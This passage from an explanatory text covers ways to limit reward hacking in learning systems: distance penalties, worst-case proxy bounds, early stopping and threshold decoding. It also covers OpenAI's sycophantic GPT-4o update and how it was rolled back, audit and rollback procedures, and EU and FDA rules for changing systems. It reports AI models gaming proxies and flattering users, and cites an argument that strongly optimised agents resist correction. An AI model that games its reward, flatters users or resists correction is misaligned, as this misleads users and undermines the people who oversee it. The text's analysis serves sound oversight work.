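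Comparing two policies' action probabilities can miss a large change in occupancy, which is how likely the system is to be in each state. Suppose a warehouse robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of turning into a side room, where it then stays. A new policy raises that chance to 1%. The action probabilities change by less than one percentage point, but the chance that the robot is in the side room after 100 steps rises from about 10% to 63%.

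Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference in occupancy with the chi-squared divergence. For each combination of situation and action, you square the new policy's frequency and divide it by the reference policy's frequency, then add up the results and subtract 1. If the reference policy reassures 1% of customers and the new one reassures everybody, the divergence is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The penalty uses the square root of the divergence, about 10. If the reference policy had reassured only 0.1% of customers, the square root would be about 32.

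The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence uses logarithms, so it gives 4.6 and 6.9 in the same two cases. Its penalty is only a little larger for behaviour that the reference policy hardly ever shows, even though people know least about the results of such behaviour.

In the *Correlated Proxies* experiments, penalising occupancy gave higher true reward in every environment than penalising action probabilities. The chi-squared version often earned more true reward than the Kullback–Leibler version and was less sensitive to the choice of λ. The lower sensitivity helps because an operator who can't measure the true reward can't use it to tune λ.

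### How far the proxy can be trusted

The right strength for the penalty depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this with r, the correlation between the two over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The definition does not cover behaviour outside that range, where a proxy is most likely to fail.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask what happens in the worst case. They consider every reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. The result is a minimum for the gain in true reward:

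guaranteed gain = r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence in occupancy. The gains are measured in standard deviations over the reference policy's behaviour.

You can split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it. The r × G term is the policy's gain on the first part. The rest of the formula is the largest loss that the policy's other changes could cause on the second part. A proxy gain of G requires a divergence of at least G², so subtracting G² leaves only the divergence that the proxy gain doesn't account for.

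If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 at a divergence of 1, the smallest possible. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.2 at a divergence of 2 and to −0.4 at 5, where the new policy could be worse than the reference policy. If the correlation is only 0.5, the guaranteed gain is −0.37 at a divergence of 2.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a penalty with a strength of √(1 − r²) when the proxy is in the same units, where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The newer method, from Liu and colleagues, uses a strength of √(1 − r²)/r. At a correlation of 0.9 the strengths are nearly equal, at 0.44 and 0.48. At 0.3 they are 0.95 and 3.2, so the newer method keeps the learner much closer to the reference policy when the proxy is poor.

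Liu and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks, four of which were versions of the traffic, lockdown, glucose and garden simulations used earlier to test reward repair. In the fifth, a language model learned from a reward model with 70 million weights, and a model with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The new method did better under the least favourable reward and remained competitive on the true one.

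The first result is unsurprising, because the method optimises for it directly. A fairer test on the traffic and lockdown tasks scored the finished policies on 1,000 randomly chosen rewards at each of several correlations. The new method had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. At some correlations, the best results came from a variant that assumes the operator knows which features of the outcome matter. That variant did worse when the true reward included features absent from its training.

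Software has to estimate the divergence, which turned out to be a weak point. Both methods train a network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. In the original version of the older method, this network got too little training, so the learner kept visiting situations that the reference policy never produced. More training reduced those visits considerably. The researchers left the remaining ones out of the worst-case scores and reported them separately, so those scores are least informative about the most unfamiliar behaviour.

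Neither method can calculate r without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they chose ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. An operator could instead estimate r from an audit sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The estimate would hold only while customers and products stayed much the same, because a new product would change the pattern of situations even if the system had done nothing unusual.

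### Stopping before the turn

A learner can also stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule for when to stop from its geometric picture, in which a learner moves through the space of possible behaviour until it reaches an edge. The operator has to supply one number, the largest possible angle between the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward.

Each time the learner reaches an edge and turns, the angle between its direction and the proxy's arrow grows. If the true reward's arrow may be up to 30 degrees from the proxy's, a step within 60 degrees of the proxy's arrow is still within 90 degrees of the true one and can't reduce the true reward, but a step beyond 60 degrees might. The learner can check the angle without seeing the true reward, because the angle also determines how fast the proxy rises. At 60 degrees, a step adds half as much to the proxy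 as a step of the same size straight along the proxy's arrow. If the possible error is 60 degrees, the limit falls to 30 degrees, and the learner has to stop as soon as its steps add less than 87% of the full amount.

This rule provably avoids a decline within the model. Its inventors acknowledge that it can give up quite a lot of reward, and they recommend it where preventing harm matters much more than performing well. Calculating the angle and the learner's exact direction also takes a lot of computation.

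In an online discussion of the work, one critic argued that real proxies work in one range of behaviour and break down completely outside it, rather than staying within a fixed error and failing gradually. For example, when a government pays for dead snakes, people may start farming snakes. One of the researchers partly agreed. The angle compares rewards across all situations equally, so two rewards can match closely in ordinary use and still have a large angle between them. A small angle is therefore a strong assumption, and checking normal behaviour can't show that it holds.

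Another reader worried that the rule would stop a game-playing agent before its first obstacle, because moving right early on also brings the character closer to falling into a pit. A bound on the angle can rule out a "true reward" as strange as falling into pits, but someone still has to justify the bound.

Most operators would do better to use direct evidence to decide when to stop optimising. For the mathematics model that trained on its own majority votes, a small set of problems with known correct answers was enough. This approach gives up much less reward than a pessimistic rule, but it works only for outcomes that somebody measures quickly enough. The support company gets its evidence a month late, so it would have to stop well before its latest figures showed a need to. An adaptive system can't stop for good, so early stopping there means limiting how far the policy may move before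 people have checked the results.

### Thresholds while the model writes

The methods so far change what a system learns. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies satisficing while a language model writes its answer and leaves the weights alone. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one quality, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above set thresholds. For each token it does the following:

1. The base model proposes a few likely next tokens.
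2. The software completes the reply from each candidate and scores the result on every quality.
3. It calculates how much weight each threshold needs. A threshold that the reply would meet anyway gets a weight of zero.
4. It makes tokens with better weighted scores more likely, draws one and moves on.

A penalty for distance keeps the choices close to those of the base model.

The case for thresholds rests on a small experiment. The researchers had a language model answer prompts from a public safety dataset, and a reward model scored how harmless each reply was on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged the same replies and rated over 90% of those scoring −12 or higher as harmless, so the researchers reason that a reply only needs to reach that score.

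On the same dataset, SITAlign's replies won or tied on helpfulness more often than those of an earlier method that combines qualities in a weighted sum. The margin was 22.3% while SITAlign kept to the harmlessness threshold, and about 10% with a threshold on humour instead. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, so the results partly reflect the kinds of replies it tends to rate highly.

Up to one reply in ten above the threshold could still be harmful, which is far too many for medical advice. The thresholds also apply to expected scores, not to each finished reply. SITAlign puts no ceiling on helpfulness, so only the distance penalty limits how hard it optimises that score. If the helpfulness score favours flattery, the method will search for the most flattering reply that is harmless enough.

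This method is useful for an adaptive system because people can change a threshold in a minute without retraining anything. But it takes a lot of computation. With ten candidates per token and two qualities, a 200-token reply requires at least 4,000 trial completions.

A simpler approach would be to write the target into a language model's instructions, for example "keep refunds at about 5% of orders". A model that follows such an instruction once may not keep following it. A proper test would run the model for hundreds of decisions, let it reach the target early, and check whether it holds steady or pushes past it. The test should include targets where too much and too little both cause harm, such as stock levels, because these will quickly expose a model that simply pursues more.

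### A breaking point nobody can find beforehand

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation whatever its developers think of their proxy. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because its capacity, its data and its training time are all finite.
2. The objective itself leaves out some of what its developers want.
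3. Harder optimisation may then do harm, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law.
4. Nobody can write the goal down mathematically, so nobody can measure how the mismatch behaves at the extremes or calculate in advance where harm begins.

Some researchers propose stopping optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin, or using a model too limited to optimise past a certain point. They think it plausible that optimising a proxy too hard causes harm by default, because the proxy omits many things people want, and those can get worse. They also expect strongly optimised agents to resist correction, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. If so, a developer who learns where the harm begins only by passing that point may be unable to correct the system.

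The fourth step is convincing as a claim about calculation, but people may still be able to notice the breaking point as they pass it. The support company could let reassurance rise by a few percentage points, wait a month and count solved problems. That approach fails when the harm is irreversible or hidden, or when the system can interfere with the count, which are the cases that worry Maier and colleagues. Their expectation that harm is the default is less convincing, because the mathematical results behind it cover only particular families of distributions.

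Their own argument also weakens their remedy, because if nobody can tell where the breaking point is, it's impossible to know whether a given safety margin is wide enough. Quantilisation and distance penalties partly avoid this difficulty because they don't require anyone to locate the breaking point, but they do require a reference policy whose average harm is known and tolerable. That is a reasonable requirement for a support desk with years of records, but a system doing work that no person has done before may have no such policy.

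### What restraint costs

In the support example, restraint seems to do almost no harm, because the signal is bad and the assistant loses only points that weren't worth having. Restraint does more harm when the learner finds something good. Suppose staff use a new diagnostic script on 1% of tickets, and it solves 80 problems per 100 while their usual method solves 68. An unrestrained learner with a sound signal would use the script on every ticket and solve 80 per 100. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 can use it on at most 10% of tickets, so it would solve at most about 69.

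The script and reassurance can't be told apart mathematically, since both are rare and both score well, but people can tell them apart. The company could try the script on a few hundred tickets and phone those customers after a month. If the problems have stayed solved, it could add the script to the reference policy. The learner could then use the script freely, while reassurance would remain as restricted as before.

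## Releasing updates and noticing when behaviour drifts

A company that lets its learning software go further once people have checked the results still has to decide what counts as passing. This decision is hardest when most of the evidence looks good but a few people are uneasy. OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days of releasing it.

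### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, engineers try out many small training changes separately and then combine them in a single model. Training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The relative weight of those signals shapes how the model behaves.

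This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Other changes involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed.

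The new model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later acknowledged that many had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice.

Four kinds of check came before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
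|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on stored prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves in practice | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

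None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had explicitly told the expert testers to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It relied on the numbers, mainly because the users who had tried the model liked it. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

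The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the early signs for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. This quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

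OpenAI's first statement blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The fuller account of 2 May promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- treat faults of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good;
- give expert testers' impressions more weight;
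- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The company made these promises within days of the rollback, so they are evidence of what it thought had gone wrong, not of how it has released models since. The promise about long-term satisfaction would help with advice that users come to regret, but it solves only part of the problem, because someone who enjoys flattery may stay satisfied for years.

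### Why the A/B test couldn't catch it

An A/B test compares two versions fairly, but only on the quantities it records. OpenAI used users' ratings as part of both the model's training and its testing. If people overrate agreeable replies, that fault raises both the training reward and the test result. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes the mechanism as tailoring replies to quirks in the people who judge them, without improving the replies.

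Testing on more users wouldn't have helped. Suppose the support company ran an A/B test with 1,000 tickets for each version and scored it on tickets that customers didn't reopen. The version that fixes problems would score about 70%, and the one that reassures everyone about 85%. That gap is about eight times what chance would normally produce, so the company would be almost certain that reassurance scores higher. It would be right, but it would still release the version that solves 30 problems per 100 instead of the one that solves 68.

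At OpenAI, the testers' unease was the best available evidence that didn't depend on what users liked. Such evidence is hard to act on, because a company that let every vague doubt block a release would release very little. One workable rule is to run a specific test for each doubt before the release goes ahead. Here, testers could have shown the model the same business plan twice, once from a user who was proud of it and once from one who doubted it, and checked whether the verdict changed.

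The GPT-4o release was a batch update, not continuous learning. Engineers trained one version partly on user feedback, tested it, and chose to release it. The episode therefore doesn't show how quickly a system that keeps learning would drift, but it does show that a company with several layers of checks can miss a fault that becomes obvious within two days of full release. Checks on a system that retrains every few hours can miss the same kinds of faults, and people have much less time to notice that a version feels off.

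### A procedure for releasing updates

An operator can prepare for such faults before the first update:

1. Freeze a comparison version. Choose a version whose behaviour people have checked, stop it from learning, and let it keep serving a small random group of customers.
2. Set up an audit sample, and keep its results out of the training data.
3. Choose guardrail measures. These are quantities that the system earns no reward for and that shouldn't get worse, such as phone calls, cancellations and refusals of dangerous requests.
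4. Write the stopping rules down before any results arrive, and name the person who can change them.
5. Release each new version in stages, starting with a small share of customers.
6. Rehearse going back to the frozen version.

The frozen version helps show whether the updates caused a bad month. If the share of solved problems falls for both versions, something outside the system has probably changed, such as a faulty new product. If it falls only for the learning version, the updates are the more likely cause. The company should assign whole customers, rather than single tickets, to each version, because a customer who has learned from the learning version not to complain would distort the frozen version's results.

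Like the ranges for recorded quantities described earlier, guardrail measures can halt updates automatically. They are less precise than an audit, but they reveal problems within days instead of after a month.

A team has to set its stopping rules before it sees any results, because once users' ratings have risen it will find reasons to discount an awkward finding. A usable rule specifies a measure, a level and an action, for example "if phone calls per customer exceed the frozen version's by 20% over three days, stop updating and return everyone to the frozen version". The level should depend on how much harm a needless halt would do compared with a missed problem. A needless halt would lose the support company only a few days of learning, so it can set the level low.

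Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a bad version reaches before the company can tell it is worse. Suppose the company handles 1,000 tickets a day, and a new version solves 60 problems per 100 where the old one solved 68. Detecting the drop takes about 34 days, because each outcome takes a month to learn and the audit then needs a few more days of tickets. In that time, about 2,750 problems that the old version would have solved go unsolved if every customer gets the new version at once, compared with about 140 if only 5% of customers get it. The new version has to stay unchanged during the trial, or the results will describe a mixture of versions.

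### How many cases an audit needs

The number of audited cases depends on how small a fall the company wants to detect. Let p₀ be the normal share of solved tickets and p₁ the share after the fall. The company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The usual approximation for the number of tickets is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

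The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 80%. For a fall from 68% to 60%, the expression in square brackets is (0.767 + 0.412) / 0.08, or about 14.74. Its square, rounded up, is 218. The company therefore follows up 218 tickets and raises the alarm if fewer than about 63% were solved.

The table assumes that staff audit 50 tickets a day and that the system updates every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does.

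| Fall in share solved | Tickets to audit | Days | Updates in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% to 50% | 44 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 68% to 60% | 218 | 4.4 | 21 |
| 68% to 64% | 858 | 17 | 82 |
| 68% to 66% | 3,400 | 68 | 326 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as much checking. This audit reveals a collapse within a day, but a decline of two points can go on for months before the audit is likely to detect it.

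These figures are optimistic because they leave out the month that each outcome takes and are based on a sudden fall. If the share slides evenly from 68% to 60% while the company collects its 218 tickets, the sample averages about 64%, and the chance of an alarm is only about 36%. The company would probably detect the problem in the next batch of tickets, but by then the share may have fallen further.

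A company that completes a batch every 4.4 days runs about 84 tests a year and should expect about four false alarms even if nothing is wrong. That's tolerable if staff investigate each alarm quickly, but if they argue each time about whether to ignore it, they will soon learn to ignore all of them.

The calculation also assumes that the 68% figure is known exactly. If the company doesn't trust that figure and compares the learning version directly with the frozen one, it needs about 445 tickets from each, or 890 in total, which takes nearly 18 days at 50 a day. It can check fewer tickets by using the historical figure to raise the alarm and auditing the frozen version heavily only after an alarm, to find out whether the updates caused the change.

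### Slower updates or more audits

An operator who wants evidence about each version can either update less often or audit more. With 50 audits a day and an update every five hours, each version gets about ten audited tickets, which is too few to tell a good version from a mediocre one. To collect 218 tickets for each version, the company would need about 1,050 audits a day. If each follow-up call takes ten minutes, that would take about 22 people instead of one. Alternatively, the company could keep its one auditor and release a new version every four or five days.

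Slower updates are clearly better for the support assistant, because its customers' problems don't change every five hours. A spam filter needs faster updates because spammers change their methods quickly, and a delay of several days would let a lot of spam through. But auditing a spam filter is also much faster and cheaper, because a person can often recognise misfiled mail at a glance. Systems that must adapt quickly but whose mistakes take a long time to appear are harder to handle.

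Releasing updates less often also makes training less effective, because training works better on data from the current version. A company can still train new candidates every few hours and release only one a week, but the later candidates would learn from conversations that an older version produced.

The company can learn far more from each audit by checking tickets where the learning and frozen versions take different approaches. The frozen version can draft a reply to every ticket without sending it, and software can mark the tickets where the approaches differ. Suppose the learning version has started to reassure 21% of customers instead of helping them properly, as the frozen version would have. The share of tickets solved falls from 68% to 60% overall, but from 68% to 30% among the marked tickets, if those were no harder than the rest. An audit of 13 marked tickets, with an alarm if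 five or fewer are solved, would then detect the change 83% of the time, with less than a 3% chance of a false alarm.

That is about a seventeenth of the work, but it depends on recognising which differences matter. Two replies to the same ticket almost always differ in wording, so someone has to define categories such as "fixes the cause" and "only reassures". If the assistant starts doing something that fits neither category, the marked tickets may not include it. The company should therefore also keep auditing a smaller random sample.

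### Going back to an earlier version

Rolling back to a previous version took OpenAI about a day because the company was trying to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A system that updates every five hours would go through nearly five more versions in that time, so the first step in a rollback is to stop the updates. A quick patch, like OpenAI's change to the system prompt, can limit the harm during the full rollback.

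Restoring the old weights may not restore the old behaviour. If the assistant keeps notes on past conversations, the old version will read notes that the faulty one wrote. Other learned settings, such as a penalty weight that changed during training, need restoring too. The company should therefore store the weights, notes and settings together as one dated copy.

If the company leaves the faulty version's conversations and scores in the training data, the next round of learning may teach the restored version the same fault. Each record needs a label showing which version produced it, so that engineers can exclude the faulty version's records. They also have to correct the reward before learning resumes, because the old reward would produce the fault again.

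Some effects will remain no matter what the company restores. A customer who has learned not to report problems won't start reporting them again just because the software has changed, and nobody can take back bad medical advice that a patient has already followed.

Every month or so, the company can rehearse a rollback by moving a small share of customers back to the frozen version and timing how long it takes. This will reveal most of the practical obstacles. For example, an old version may fail because another team has since changed a database or tool it uses, and the company should discover this before an emergency. The frozen version also goes out of date as products change. People should replace it when necessary, but only with a version they have audited as thoroughly as the first.

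### Rules for products that change after approval

Regulators face the same problem when a maker wants to change a product they have already assessed. Requiring a new application for every update delays improvements, but if no update requires one, the original assessment soon becomes out of date.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with this through predetermined change control plans. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain the changes the maker intends to make, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application. The maker can then introduce any change the plan describes without applying again.

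The maker of software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new models of scanner, and promise to release the updated version only if it finds at least as many strokes as before on a fixed set of test scans. In effect, the FDA would be approving both the software and a procedure for changing it.

The FDA first published final guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), and the current version dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

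The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, which include certain AI used in recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and medical devices. A customer-support assistant would usually fall outside this group. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

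Recital 128 of the EU AI Act explains that changes caused by a system's continued learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. CERRE, a research centre on regulation, received support or input for the work from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

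CERRE notes that how widely the provider draws those limits is a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment spares the provider later ones. But a description broad enough to cover any change would protect nobody. Providers also can't yet be sure which changes require a new assessment. CERRE gives the example of an employer that retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well the software works for different groups. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

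An update can also stay within its limits and still cause harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be after the operation. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on data from more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly people. But the makers of the alarm system tested it with the old estimates, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Separate audits of the two systems could miss this, so somebody has to measure what happens to the patients.

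### Feedback loops and the new European dates

The AI Act's robustness requirements also concern systems that influence their own data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops among the causes of distribution shift, alongside ordinary causes such as a hospital buying a new X-ray machine. A provider that tests only on pre-release data would miss both kinds of shift.

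The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. One new article allows but does not require companies to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct harmful bias. For systems that are not high-risk, it specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This could help an operator who wants to check outcomes separately for each group of people but has no record of who belongs to which group.

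The amendment also postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with an optional template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |
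| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Most high-risk systems on sale before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For an adaptive system, people could disagree about whether learned behaviour is part of the design. A provider could say that the design is the learning procedure, which has stayed the same, while a customer could reply that the product now makes different decisions.

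Once the rules apply, providers must also monitor their systems after sale. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* reproduces a recital that describes this monitoring as key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. The recital also says that providers should report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Such reports matter, but they arrive after the harm. The monitoring will protect people from slow declines only if it includes something like an audit sample.

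### Testing weights that keep changing

An opinion column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, argues that continual learning will make the present approach to AI safety useless. Developers now test a model, freeze its weights and release it. If the weights keep changing, according to the column, those tests show only what the model could do when it was tested. The column cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which language models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights. A small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% of them.

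The column is right that testing one version does not test its successors. Its warning that models may lose their safeguards as their weights change also fits what Shao and colleagues found in self-trained models. But it goes too far in concluding that testing before release can't help, because a company can test more than one version.

The support company can test the learning procedure by running hundreds of updates on simulated customers, as in the test for auto-induced shift described earlier. That would have shown that its assistant moves towards reassurance. The company can also test every new version automatically before releasing it, as Cursor does and as a Seldonian algorithm requires.

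An early test can also remain informative if the company limits how much the system's behaviour may change. Suppose tests show that the original version solves 68 tickets per 100, and the current version handles 95% of tickets the same way. Even if it fails on every ticket it handles differently, it still solves at least 63 per 100, as long as the tickets haven't changed. If it handles more than 8% differently, the tests no longer guarantee the floor of 60, and the company needs a new audit.

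This guarantee is useful for common outcomes but offers almost no protection against rare disasters. If the original version gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 replies, a change in 5% of replies could in principle raise that to one in 20. Filters and withheld permissions are still needed to prevent rare harms.

The column also makes frozen models sound safer than they are. It says that nothing a released model encounters becomes part of the model. That is true of the weights, but stored memories can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The GPT-4o update passed its tests and still went wrong within days. Any system needs checks after release, and one that keeps learning needs them more often.

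For the harms that remain, the column proposes strict liability for the companies that deploy such models, whatever precautions they took. Developers would be responsible only for building safeguards that survive continual learning, much as an electricity company's responsibility ends at the meter. The comparison is weak when the developer also supplies the learning procedure and the reward, because these determine what the model learns from its users. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the original provider is responsible for the changes it planned, and another company that makes a substantial modification takes on a provider's duties.

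Strict liability would at least give deployers a reason to pay for audits. But a deployer who finds a fault can act on it only if the developer has provided a way to stop the learning and restore an earlier version.
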